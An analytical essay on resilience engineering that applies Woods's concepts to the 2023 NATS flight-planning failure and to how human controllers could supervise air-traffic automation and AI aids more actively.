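In 2015 Woods identified four ways researchers used the word "resilience". Some meant rebound, which is returning to normal after a disruption. Others meant robustness, which is withstanding a wider range of disruptions. Woods was more interested in what he named graceful extensibility, the ability to extend capacity when an event goes beyond the range anyone prepared for. The fourth meaning, sustained adaptability, is arranging a network of people and organisations so that they keep this ability for years as technology and demands change.

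An organisation can gain one kind of resilience and lose another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power-line poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make rebound harder. A utility that buys them will lose fewer poles in a storm but may have more trouble with those it does lose.

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) contrasts graceful extensibility with brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes graceful extensibility in practice. When a completely new failure occurs, one the system was not designed to handle, operators work out what to do on the fly and change the system until it functions again.

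Woods published the full theory in 2018. He derives ten propositions, which he calls proto-theorems, from the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change never stops. His basic unit is anything that can adapt its own behaviour, such as a controller, a team or a company. Each unit can do a limited range of things, and the part of that range it is not yet using is its capacity for manoeuvre. A unit is saturated when current demands have used up this capacity.

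Woods recommends watching the risk of saturation, which compares the capacity a unit has left with what current and coming events will require. Suppose an air traffic controller can handle 15 aircraft at a time and has 10. A thunderstorm sends four more through her sector. Then her conflict detector starts giving odd results, and checking it takes as much attention as three aircraft would. She now has the equivalent of 17 aircraft and is saturated. A minute earlier her work looked fine because all 14 aircraft were safely apart, but she had room for only one more.

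An overloaded unit needs help from its neighbours. When an air traffic controller has too many aircraft to handle, a colleague can take over part of her sector, or the next sector can hold some aircraft back. But neighbours can also add to the overload. If the controllers in the next sector are busy too, they may protect themselves by handing over their own aircraft early, which uses up the little capacity she has left.

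Woods argues that most systems are more brittle than the people in charge of them realise. A system's limits are uncertain and keep moving, and staff quietly compensate whenever the system approaches those limits. A manager who sees only the good results may then cut the spare people or time that produced them.

Woods bases the theory of graceful extensibility on case studies of organisations that stretched successfully and of others that collapsed. The cases show that both outcomes occur, but not how often. The reasoning also risks being circular, because Woods defines brittleness as having too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. Anyone who looks only at outcomes will therefore conclude that an organisation had too little of it after every collapse and enough after every success. The theory is more convincing when someone can measure the remaining capacity before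 the outcome is known.

### Three ways that adaptation fails

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe three ways organisations fail even though the people in them are trying to adapt.

Decompensation means falling behind a growing disturbance. At first people or automatic controls compensate, and performance stays about the same. Eventually they have nothing left to add, and performance drops sharply. Bainbridge described the same pattern when she warned about automatic controllers that hide a fault. In Woods and Branlat's examples from urban firefighting, a commander who waits until he definitely needs another crew will get it too late, because the crew still has to drive there. Good commanders call early and try to keep somebody in reserve. Woods names skill at anticipation as the protection against decompensation.

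Groups work at cross-purposes when each does something sensible for itself but together they make things worse. In a crowded hospital, a ward that delays accepting a new patient protects its own nurses, but the patient waits in the emergency department, leaving staff there less room for the next ambulance. The remedy is coordination across roles and levels, which requires somebody who can see more than one group's problem.

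The third pattern is staying with an approach that no longer fits. People keep doing what worked before and explain away the evidence against it, especially under pressure to keep production going. Woods gives the example of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after NASA discounted signs that it was operating well outside its limits. He thinks organisations have to revise their ideas as the evidence comes in, before a failure forces them to.

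### The law of stretched systems

Spare capacity also disappears when nothing is going wrong. Organisations use improvements to increase output, a pattern Woods calls the law of stretched systems. Suppose a new tool lets a controller handle 15 aircraft as comfortably as she used to handle 12. If traffic stayed the same, she would have room for three more when something surprising happened. But her managers see that room as waste on an ordinary day, so they accept more flights or roster fewer controllers until she is as busy as before. If the tool then fails, she has three more aircraft than she can comfortably handle without it.

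In Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods pairs the law of stretched systems with the law of fluency, which is that people who adapt well make difficult work look easy. The two laws reinforce each other, because managers are more likely to remove a margin if they have never seen anyone need it.

Organisations can resist this tendency, so "law" is a strong word for it. Aviation regulators, for instance, make airliners carry reserve fuel, which airlines can't sell as extra range. Keeping a margin seems to need such a rule, or a manager willing to defend an expense that usually has no visible benefit.

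### The flight plan that stopped the system

NATS, the company that controls aircraft flying over the UK, lost automatic processing of flight plans for almost six hours on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday and one of the busiest days of the year. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, appointed an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) puts the number of people affected at over 700,000 and the total cost at probably £75 million to £100 million.

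The system that failed is a converter. EUROCONTROL collects flight plans from airlines, adds extra waypoints (named points along the route) and sends each plan to the countries concerned. In the UK, a message switch receives the plan and passes it to the converter. The converter extracts the part of the route in UK airspace and sends it to the flight data processing system, which supplies data to the controllers.

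At 08:32 the converter received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. It found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit. It correctly rejected the first two candidates because EUROCONTROL had added them and they were missing from the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The converter accepted the match and so calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

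The software detected that this was impossible and, as its designers intended, disconnected itself so that it could not send corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, repeated the error and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, and was in a different room. But it ran the same software as the primary system, because NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, had intended it mainly for hardware failures. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing so more widely.

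NATS maintains that nobody could reasonably have predicted the failure. It required a flight plan with six attributes at once, including two waypoints with the same code on opposite sides of the UK, and none of the more than 15 million plans the converter had handled since 2018 had that combination. But duplicate codes were a familiar problem. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another, and NATS's design document had described the logic for handling them, which Frequentis Comsoft mistakenly left out of the
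converter.

An addendum to the CAA panel's report further weakens the claim that the failure was unpredictable. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have set this plan aside for a person to handle and carried on with the rest. That version's separate check would have caught the nonsensical route, but the check was missing after Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the software in 2021. The failure illustrates Leveson's objection to relying on people to adapt when engineers could remove the hazard.

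NATS also defended the decision to stop the whole converter, arguing that the software could not distinguish one bad plan from many and that skipping a message might have corrupted later updates to the same flight. The panel was not persuaded and concluded that the design should have included a better option, such as a way to quarantine the plan. The discovery that the 2018 version could do this in this case supports the panel's conclusion.

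The shutdown protected controllers by turning bad data into an obvious stoppage with an alarm, so nobody had to notice a subtle error on a screen. The case therefore offers no evidence about the failures that people miss in laboratory studies, where the automation keeps running and its output looks normal.

### Keeping the remaining traffic safe

NATS had planned for losing the converter, but not for a flight plan that would stop it again after every restart. It therefore had to run one operation to keep flights safe without the converter and, at the same time, another to find the fault. The table is based on the CAA panel's timeline and gives local times.

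| Time | Finding the fault | Managing traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Converter and backup stop | Staff start entering plan data by hand |
| 08:59 | Engineers try restarting the software | |
| 09:06 | Engineers phone the on-call specialist | |
| 10:00 | | Supervisors agree what limits they would impose |
| 11:00 | | Limit of 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | Specialist reaches the control centre | |
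| 11:53 | Engineers contact the design expert | |
| 12:30 | | Limit of 60 flights an hour |
| 12:39 | Design expert calls the manufacturer | |
| 12:58 | Manufacturer directs staff to isolate the bad message | |
| 13:00 | | Limit of 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | |
| 15:24 | | NATS starts easing the limits |
| 18:03 | | Last limit ends |

The first protection was the flight data processing system's store of flight plans, which always covers the next four hours, so controllers did not run out of information at 08:32. The stored plans began to go out of date at once, because airlines change routes and departure times, aircraft change speed and level, and the converter was no longer passing those changes on.

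Staff could enter changes by hand, but they could process only about 60 plans an hour, roughly 8% of the converter's usual rate at busy times. The converter usually handles 700 to 800 plans an hour at those times and about 900 at its peak. The control centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for this work because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the converter rejected. The other centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter complete plans.

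The four-hour store gave NATS less than four hours to respond. NATS told the panel that after about two hours there would be more changes than staff could enter, however many plans were in the store. It also had to act early because limits on departures take time to work, and aircraft that have already taken off will still arrive. NATS found that some of its staff thought limits would be necessary only near the end of the four hours, while those in air traffic operations expected them much sooner. Their understanding converged during the day, but a shared estimate of when limits would be needed would have been useful at 08:32.

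Limiting traffic is a standard procedure, in which NATS asks EUROCONTROL to delay departures, but the supervisors had to use their judgement to choose the limits. They considered setting many small local limits, decided that these would be too hard to set up and monitor, and limited traffic across the whole of UK airspace instead. They began at 360 flights an hour, about 75% of expected demand, while most of the stored data was still good. At 12:20 they decided to cut the limit to 60 from 12:30, and at 13:00 they reduced it to 30.

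The final limit was half the number of flight plans that staff could enter in an hour, presumably because staff also had to update flights already in the air, which they dealt with first, and flights arriving from outside Europe, which the limits did not cover. Within those limits, staff looked for individual flights that could safely leave without waiting for a slot.

In Woods's terms, NATS avoided decompensation. Its capacity to supply accurate data was shrinking, and the supervisors cut demand before controllers had to deal with aircraft they knew nothing about. The supervisors had agreed on the first limits an hour before these took effect, while the store still held plenty of usable plans. Woods recommends this kind of anticipation, although it also helped that they could estimate how the problem would grow.

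NATS examined radar recordings, safety reports and alerts from 08:32 to 17:00 and found no safety event caused by the failure. NATS was reviewing its own work, and the last traffic restriction ended an hour after the period it examined, but the CAA panel also found no reported safety occurrence that resulted directly from the failure. The day was a success judged by what went wrong in the air, but a bad one judged by how much went right, because about a quarter of planned flights did not operate.

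### Four hours to find one message

Finding the fault went less well. The message switch keeps each plan in a queue until the converter confirms that it has processed the plan. The converter had shut down before confirming this one, so it stayed at the front of the queue. Whenever engineers restarted the converter and it reconnected, the switch sent the same plan and the converter shut down again. Engineers had set up a second queue to hold back new messages, but they did not know that the plan causing the shutdowns was still in the first.

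Each machine was doing what its designers had specified. Skraaning would call this a systemic failure, because the problem arose from the interaction between two systems and NATS's engineers mostly knew each system separately. The specialist and the design expert understood the converter in detail. Frequentis Comsoft, which had designed both systems, knew how they worked together.

NATS organises its engineers in four levels. First-level engineers are always on site and each cover 50 to 60 systems, so they know standard checks and restarts rather than the details of any one system. A second-level specialist covers about five systems. The third level is design experts, who work office hours, and the fourth is the manufacturer. On a bank holiday only the first level was on site.

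The specialist began helping by phone at 09:06, but he had to be on site for the complete restart he wanted to try. At 10:12 he agreed to come in, and he arrived at 11:47 after traffic slowed his drive. The complete restart failed several times. The design expert, contacted more than three hours into the incident, found an error message that he had never seen and called Frequentis Comsoft.

The call to the manufacturer began after 4 hours and 7 minutes, and the manufacturer had the bad message isolated 19 minutes later. About 93% of the total time therefore passed before anybody spoke to the people who knew how to isolate it. An earlier call might have taken longer, because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several possible causes by the time the actual call began. NATS still concluded that earlier contact would most likely have shortened the incident.

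The restarts look like staying with a plan that no longer fits, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Restarting is reasonable to try when a computer system stops, and a complete restart does more than a software restart. Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that NATS's engineers could not reasonably have found the cause without its help. The engineers' reasoning was sound enough, but they needed that help sooner.

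The engineers called for help in the order that the procedures laid down. NATS's report lists this as a positive outcome but also recommends changing the procedures. In Hollnagel's vocabulary, work-as-done was close to work-as-imagined, and both were too slow for this failure. Each level mistakenly waited until the one below had run out of ideas. NATS now wants a time limit or some other trigger for calling the supplier, though it notes that engineers who are briefing a supplier are not working on the fault.

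Nobody was responsible for tracking how long the whole incident was taking. Technical, operational and executive teams made decisions jointly. The CAA panel lists the lack of a single incident manager among the causes of delay, along with missing documentation of how the systems connected and trouble verifying the specialist's login. NATS accepts that one person with an overview might have escalated faster, but notes that one person can lose track of a complicated incident. It suggests looking at the emergency services, which make decisions jointly but may put one commander in overall charge.

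More staff would have been of limited help. A second-level specialist already on site could have tried the complete restart, and seen it fail, about an hour and a half earlier, but this would have been useful only if someone had then called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. Calling the company at ten o'clock would have cost very little. NATS told the CAA panel that keeping these specialists on site at all times would take 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. Given what the incident had cost everyone else, the panel recommended extra cover at busy times instead.

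People improvised well in places. NATS found that staff came in early, stayed late and took calls while off duty on a public holiday. Rosters did not show this adaptive capacity, and an organisation cannot be sure of having it next time.

### Who absorbed the shortage

NATS stayed within its limits partly by passing the problem to other organisations. EUROCONTROL held aircraft on the ground, which was a planned way of lending capacity. Airlines and airports then had to find room for the aircraft and passengers that could not leave. Many were already working at or near full capacity, and the CAA panel reports that traffic limits can overwhelm them when they are.

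The limits ended at 18:03 on Monday, but aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and some crews had reached their maximum working hours. Jet2 still had overnight delays on Thursday because it was short of aircraft. The last effects recorded at Bristol Airport came a week after the failure. Spare aircraft and crew were a major reason some airlines recovered faster than others.

This fits the law of stretched systems quite well. Airlines pay for spare aircraft every day but rarely need them. The history of the converter fits too. In the late 1990s staff did most of this work by hand, and by 2004 it was largely automatic. By 2023 the manual reserve had shrunk to seven terminals for correcting rejected plans. NATS estimated that restoring 80% of the converter's capacity by hand would take about 200 more people and £10.75 million a year, and would introduce more errors. The CAA panel agreed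 that this was not worth doing. The investigations do not show that automation caused traffic to grow, so the fit is only suggestive, but returning to manual work was clearly no longer realistic.

Airlines and the people at the manual terminals also appear to have worked at cross-purposes. During a disruption, airlines commonly file new routes and departure times to avoid the worst of it. This is sensible for each airline, but the people at the terminals have to enter every change by hand. The panel describes this as a general pattern and gives no count for 28 August.

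Poor communication made it harder for airlines and airports to act together. NATS's engineers warned the operations supervisors at 09:23, but NATS did not contact EUROCONTROL until 10:43 and did not hold its first call with airlines and airports until about 11:45. One group of regional airports learned of the failure from BBC News. According to Gatwick's records, NATS said at 11:40 that it had identified the fault, more than an hour before the manufacturer isolated the message. By 12:30, according to the airline TUI, Gatwick was asking airlines to cancel 80% of their flights.

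Most of the airlines and airports told the CAA panel that an earlier warning would have helped, even if the problem had turned out to be minor. NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. Both views are reasonable, but the panel recommended earlier notice and regular updates. An airline warned at 09:30 can at least find out which of its aircraft and crews are free.

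### What NATS and the regulator learned

NATS quickly added filters to the message switch to keep similar flight plans from reaching the converter, and it permanently fixed the software within three weeks. These measures deal with this combination of waypoints. The CAA also intends to make sure the converter can keep running when it meets an error nobody has specified, which would help with other failures too.

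Investigators of a major NATS failure on 12 December 2014 had already criticised the lack of planning and coordination for such events. Nine years later the panel was recommending regular joint rehearsals by airlines, airports and air traffic control. It also thought realistic testing would have shown beforehand that NATS's conference-call system could not handle the number of people who needed it. NATS has since moved those calls to Microsoft Teams.

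The regulator had not audited the 2021 rewrite or any other upgrade to the converter, mainly because it expected, correctly, that they would have little effect on safety. But it did not ordinarily consider how much traffic the UK would lose if staff had to fall back on manual work, and the panel recommended that it start doing so.

NATS reported that its systems change so often that keeping an up-to-date map of how they all connect is "effectively impossible". It classed this as a minor finding, but the CAA panel called it a major one because engineers had lost hours when they did not understand a connection. NATS once planned to replace the converter and the flight data processing system by 2015, and now expects to do so in 2030. The panel warns that the people who know how to maintain the present systems will have retired by then.

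## What would Safety-II change in the supervision of an automated system?

The NATS converter stopped when it failed, but a supervisor has a harder job when software keeps running while its output gradually gets worse. Safety-II has no standard job description for her, but its proponents' work on teamwork, spare capacity and everyday practice implies one. She would get involved earlier, while the automation still seems to be working, and her organisation would use her small corrections to improve the automation.

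### Two jobs for one controller

An air traffic controller might work with software that predicts conflicts and resolves them itself by sending aircraft small changes of speed or heading. Her managers could define her job in either of these ways.

| | Alarm-based design | Involved design |
|---|---|---|
| What she watches | Whether the aid's output stays within set limits | The traffic, and how much correcting the aid is doing |
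| When she acts | When an alarm sounds | When the aid's behaviour looks unusual, even within limits |
| What she can do | Switch off the aid and take over | Also restrict the aid, take one problem away from it, or ask for less traffic |
| What happens to small corrections | Nobody studies them unless there is an incident | She reports them, and designers look for patterns |

Suppose the wind at high altitude changes, and the forecast that the aid relies on becomes badly wrong. The aid's predictions are then wrong too, so it keeps issuing speed changes. For twenty minutes every aircraft stays legally separated. Under the alarm-based design, the controller has nothing to act on until the predicted distance between two aircraft falls below the limit. Because the forecast error affects every prediction, several alarms then sound close together, and she has to take over a full sector when it is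 hardest to manage.

Under the involved design, she notices that one flight has just had its third speed change in five minutes. She asks the pilot about the wind, learns that the forecast is wrong, sets the aid to leave more space between aircraft and handles the tightest pair herself. Later she reports the correction, and an engineer checks whether other sectors had the same problem.

The alarm-based design has advantages. Managers can train people for it and check afterwards whether the supervisor did what it required. It should work well for failures that designers foresaw, and they could add an alarm for wrong winds once somebody had thought of that failure. A sensible version of the involved design would keep the limits and alarms and add to them.

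It is uncertain whether the additions would catch more unanticipated failures. Doing more of the work by hand made the students in the Griffiths experiment faster, but not reliably better at catching what the software missed. Telling a controller to keep a working picture of the traffic is also not enough, because she has to do some of the thinking that produces it.

In an experiment described in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025), Buçinca and colleagues gave some of their 199 participants interfaces that forced them to analyse an AI recommendation more actively. These participants relied on bad recommendations less than people whose interface only explained the recommendation, but they liked the experience less. A control room could similarly have the controller predict the conflicts for one aircraft in ten before the aid displays its answer. This would take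 her a few seconds each time, and she might well resent it.

### Software that people can read and steer

A design that involves the supervisor depends on what the aid lets her see and change. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two properties designers should build in from the start. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to.

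In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) derived four requirements for coordination from the way people work together. People need an agreement to work together, usually unspoken, which includes warning the others before dropping out. They have to be able to predict and to redirect one another. They also need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions about the situation.

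Common ground takes effort even when everyone has the same display. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared screen. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he phoned to make sure. An aid that puts a warning on a controller's screen has the same problem, because she may not have noticed the warning.

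Klein and colleagues give aircraft icing as an example of the hidden compensation that Bainbridge warned about. An autopilot can correct for uneven ice on the wings without showing the crew that it is doing so. When the crew have to take over, they are unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch during the handover.

The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues think such thresholds generally trigger too early or too late, because the right moment depends on the situation. An alarm at 6 miles of predicted separation would sound constantly on an afternoon when controllers are safely spacing arrivals at 5.5 miles, and people would learn to dismiss it. In the wind example, the same alarm sounds only after twenty minutes of trouble.

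A better signal might be how much of its permitted range the aid is using. If it may change speeds by up to 6% and normally uses 1 or 2%, a run of 5% changes means that little room is left. This applies Woods's idea of remaining capacity to a machine. However, it reveals only failures in which the aid uses more of its range than usual. It would have missed the failure in Borghini's simulation, where the solver marked aircraft as dealt with when it had done nothing.

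Predictability can conflict with other design goals, such as adaptability. Klein and colleagues point out that software that adapts to its operator becomes harder for her to predict, so she may stop adapting to it. A conflict aid that learned each controller's preferences might be pleasant to use for months and then confuse a colleague who took over the desk.

They recommend making the system directable through policies, which are limits that people can change while it runs, without rewriting the software. A controller might forbid the aid to turn aircraft toward a thunderstorm for the next hour. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes the options between accepting everything the system does and pressing an emergency stop. His simplest example is a driver who pauses automatic parking while small children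 walk past. She could also steer for a while herself, or temporarily make the system turn sooner to protect a tree. Each intervention ends after a set time or event, and the automation resumes.

This spares people from having to remember to switch everything back. But a controller who had forgotten that her restriction expired at three o'clock would have the same problem as a pilot who doesn't notice that the autopilot has changed mode. Herrmann therefore requires the system to make the resumption clear.

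Even a well-designed display may not give people much insight into a complicated model. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that people will understand an AI system or intervene reliably. In the wind example, the controller needs to know that three speed changes in five minutes is odd. She can learn this from watching ordinary days, without understanding the aid's calculations.

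### Authority, help and feedback

Liu and colleagues observe that noticing something odd has limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system or redirect a case. Many companies already give workers the right to stop a job that looks unsafe. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) express reservations about this right because it can shift responsibility for finding hazards from managers to front-line workers without reducing the pressure to keep working.

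An air traffic controller can't stop aircraft in flight, so she needs the authority to reduce the number coming in, on evidence that may turn out to be nothing and without having to win an argument first. Provan and colleagues call this a sacrifice judgement, a decision to give up some production temporarily because the operation is too close to its limits. They want managers to treat these decisions as successes, for example by celebrating when the company loses a contract because its price included the cost of safety.

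Gaube and colleagues list intermediate options in their air traffic control example. A controller can change the aid's recommendation, check it with a pilot or colleague, or switch off one function in some situations and do that part by hand. Controllers decide for their own sectors, while supervisors decide whether to turn a whole system off. This division is reasonable, but a controller who suspects the whole system has to persuade a supervisor who isn't looking at the same traffic.

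She may also need somebody to take over some of her work. Provan and colleagues recommend that organisations keep a current list of the people and equipment they could move at short notice. Liu and colleagues warn that a team can look well coordinated and still be fragile if every difficult case ends up with the same specialist. They also note that the best person to help may be busy when the problem comes.

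A colleague is not necessarily a good check on the machine. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube in which wrong diagnostic advice made physicians less accurate at reading chest X-rays, whether they believed the advice came from an AI system or a human expert. A colleague who glances at the machine's answer and agrees with it could make a wrong answer more convincing.

Finally, everyday corrections must reach people who can change the software. In Gaube and colleagues' example, the system logs which recommendations controllers accept and reject, experienced controllers look for errors that recur across sectors, and engineers turn these into technical requirements for developers. Liu and colleagues suggest recording near misses, overrides and the time taken to recover.

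Suppose controllers make 200 corrections in a month, and 140 of them add space between aircraft in strong winds. Designers then have good reason to examine how the aid handles wind. Herrmann would regard so many corrections as a design fault, because people should not have to intervene routinely, and would reconfigure or replace the system. If the repair works, 60 corrections a month remain. But as Bainbridge would recognise, controllers now have fewer occasions to practise and less reason to keep checking.

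The count of corrections is also ambiguous, so someone has to review the cases to find out why it has risen. Corrections may increase because the aid has got worse, because the traffic has changed, or because controllers have lost confidence in the aid after one bad experience.

### Plan and revise

*Safety II professionals* is mainly about safety specialists, whose job is to manage safety rather than run the operation, and is written for them. Provan and colleagues contrast two ways of doing this work. Under centralised control ("plan and conform"), which they equate with Safety-I, experts decide what is safe and everyone else follows the plan. Under guided adaptability ("plan and revise"), their version of Safety-II, experts still make a plan but expect it to be incomplete, and help people change it safely.

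Guided adaptability has four capacities: anticipating future problems, keeping reserves ready, sharing information across departments, and learning from daily work. These resemble Hollnagel's four abilities, and the main difference is the sharing of information. The NATS failure shows why that capacity belongs on the list, because engineers, supervisors, airlines and the manufacturer each had information that the others needed.

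Provan and colleagues cite a survey of 5,495 safety specialists in 12 countries, which found 22 tasks that more than 60% of respondents in every country performed. These included writing procedures, checking whether people followed them, inspecting equipment and investigating accidents. Under guided adaptability, specialists would spend more time than they do now watching ordinary work, finding out where people had to improvise, and negotiating for more staff or less output.

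Suppose a specialist finds that controllers on the night shift routinely set the conflict aid to leave 8 miles between aircraft, when the procedure specifies 6. Under plan and conform, she records a deviation and tells them to stop. Under plan and revise, she asks why they do it. If they have noticed that the aid reacts late to fast-climbing aircraft, she should support the habit and report the problem to the designers. If the extra space pushes aircraft into the next sector and overloads a colleague there, she should end it.

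In this example, the hardest part of the method is deciding which adaptations to support and which to discourage. Provan and colleagues say that specialists have to make this decision, and concede that the difficulty "should not be underestimated". They offer no test for telling a good adaptation from a dangerous one that hasn't caused an accident yet. A habit can work for years because the conditions in which it fails are rare.

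Provan and colleagues would keep both approaches, as EUROCONTROL's 2013 white paper does, with the plan as the reasonable place to begin. This makes the proposal more practical but less distinctive. Most good control rooms already let experienced people depart from a procedure in an emergency, so the proposal differs from current practice in what happens on ordinary days.

They call their description of the new role tentative and based on their own interpretation of theory. They also say there is no compelling evidence that safety specialists, working as they do now, improve safety outcomes. That is a fair criticism of existing practice, but they have no outcome data for the new role either.

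### Similar advice from people who study AI

Several groups have recently published frameworks for overseeing AI systems, and much of their advice would suit the involved design. None of the frameworks discussed here starts from resilience engineering, although some draw on closely related work.

Gaube and colleagues developed their account of oversight from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. They divide oversight into at least three layers. In air traffic control, controllers check individual outputs as they appear, supervisors and engineers look for patterns and change the system, and compliance staff make sure everyone follows the rules. Information has to pass between the layers so that a controller's correction can reach a developer.

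They also break supervision into conditions that a manager can check one at a time. For monitoring, the relevant information has to exist, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervening, she has to be able to act, and a useful action has to be available. In the wind example, the aid's speed changes might be missing from her screen, or visible but lost among other symbols. She might see them and think they were normal, or recognise the problem but lack permission to restrict the aid. Each weakness needs a different repair, so this list is more useful to a designer than a general instruction to support human flexibility.

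Gaube and colleagues cite Bainbridge and the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen in their main text, but not Hollnagel or Woods. Their work is still only partly independent of Safety-II, because Provan and colleagues name Rasmussen, alongside Woods and Hollnagel, among the writers who made adaptability important in safety management. Gaube and colleagues also define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a Safety-I measure. Apparently one can recommend much of what Safety-II recommends without changing the definition of safety.

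*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) starts from research on what makes jobs satisfying. It reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists supervised an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses and focus on likely errors or borderline cases.

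Participants said they needed a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other supervisors. Faas and colleagues based their design advice on these accounts of how people experienced the job and on theory. A person grading tests can also put a difficult answer aside, which a controller can't do with an aircraft. But the complaint about checking everything applies to the controller too, and a supervisor who finds the work pointless is unlikely to do it well for years.

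Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, write about AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Their concept of resilience comes mostly from research on infrastructure and crisis management. They describe four arrangements: the AI runs without routine human involvement, a person supervises it and can step in, a person must approve each important action, or people set the goals and limits within which it works. They recommend the second for stable operations and the fourth for unexpected crises.

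Switching between arrangements is the weak point. Sharma and Pursiainen label the supervisor in stable operations "passive", yet she may be the first person in a position to notice that operations are no longer stable. The alarm-based design gives a controller this passive role. The involved design is meant to keep her informed enough to know when to switch.

Liu and colleagues rely on studies of stress, disasters and workplace learning, and Herrmann on research into human-centred AI. People from these different fields all recommend visible automation, partial interventions, real authority and feedback to designers, so the advice probably reflects more than the habits of one field. Their agreement is still limited evidence, because most of them also draw on the same decades of automation research, and they present arguments, workshops and worked examples rather than trials of the whole arrangement.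 Gaube and colleagues tested their framework by filling in its template for four fields, including air traffic control. This revealed gaps in responsibility, but it could not show whether anybody would catch more failures.

### Three aircraft too many

Early involvement matters most when automation has let a controller take on more traffic than she could manage without it. The following figures are hypothetical, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

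Suppose a controller can handle 10 aircraft by hand and has 13 with the aid. Each aircraft spends 13 minutes in her sector, so on average one enters and one leaves every minute. Then the aid fails, and she takes 2 minutes to recognise the failure. Her neighbours need another 5 minutes to stop sending aircraft, because those near the boundary are already on their way. During these 7 minutes aircraft enter as fast as they leave, so she still has 13. After that no more enter, one leaves each minute, and she is down to 10 in 3 more minutes.

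2 + 5 + (13 − 10) ÷ 1 = 10 minutes

An airliner flying at 510 knots covers 85 nautical miles in that time. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Situation | Calculation | Minutes until she is within her limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours stop all new traffic | 2 + 5 + 3 | 10 |
| Neighbours can only halve new traffic | 2 + 5 + 3 ÷ 0.5 | 13 |
| She is out of practice and can handle only 8 | 2 + 5 + 5 | 12 |
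| A colleague beside her takes one aircraft a minute | 2 + 3 | 5 |
| She asked for less traffic 8 minutes before the failure | Already at 10 | 0 |

The last row gives the strongest argument for the involved design. If the controller notices odd behaviour 8 minutes before the aid fails, her neighbours have 5 minutes to respond and the traffic has 3 minutes to fall. This argument only covers failures that give an early sign; for any other failure, one of the other rows applies.

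Something has to supply the missing capacity for those 10 minutes. The aid's last instructions might keep the aircraft apart for that long, but she can't count on them if the aid was giving bad advice before she noticed. A qualified colleague could take three aircraft if he is nearby and knows roughly what the traffic is doing. Otherwise, the safe course is to keep the sector at 10 aircraft even while the aid works.

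One standby controller for four sectors is enough if the aid fails in only one of them. But if all four run the same software and receive the same wrong forecast, they have 12 aircraft too many between them, and each controller's neighbours are also trying to get rid of traffic. NATS's backup converter had the same weakness. The number of standby controllers therefore has to match the number of sectors where the aid could fail at the same time.

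### What the involved design costs

Staffing is the most obvious expense. In the example, four controllers with the aid handle 52 aircraft, and a standby makes five staff. Five controllers working by hand could handle 50, if the airspace divided neatly into five sectors. The standby therefore uses up nearly all the labour that the aid saves. The aid may still be worth having because it can reduce delays or catch human errors, but managers who bought it to save staff will be under strong pressure to remove the standby.

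Managers could instead accept a lower peak. Limiting each sector to 10 aircraft, rather than the 13 the aid would allow, gives up 23% of the traffic. A limit of 11 or 12 would leave a controller with fewer excess aircraft to shed, and managers could raise it when a colleague is free to help. Someone would still have to explain to airlines why flights are delayed while the equipment is working.

Accountability also becomes harder. Under the alarm-based design, an investigator can check when the alarm sounded and when the controller responded, but under the involved design he has to decide, already knowing the outcome, whether a reasonable controller would have worried about a third speed change in five minutes. Gaube and colleagues warn that human overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused, and a vague duty to notice trouble early makes it easier to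 blame them. Provan and colleagues want workers to be able to use their judgement without fear of punishment, but an organisation also has to deal with careless judgement. Writing down in advance which signs entitle a controller to reduce traffic without further justification would help, although no such list can cover every failure.

Some interventions will be unnecessary. Suppose the aid behaves oddly without failing twenty times for each time it fails, and the controller holds back three aircraft whenever it behaves oddly. She needlessly delays 60 flights to avoid one overload. Most people would accept a few minutes' delay for 60 flights to avoid ten dangerous minutes. With two thousand false signs for each failure, she would needlessly delay 6,000 flights, and her managers would reasonably ask for a better signal.

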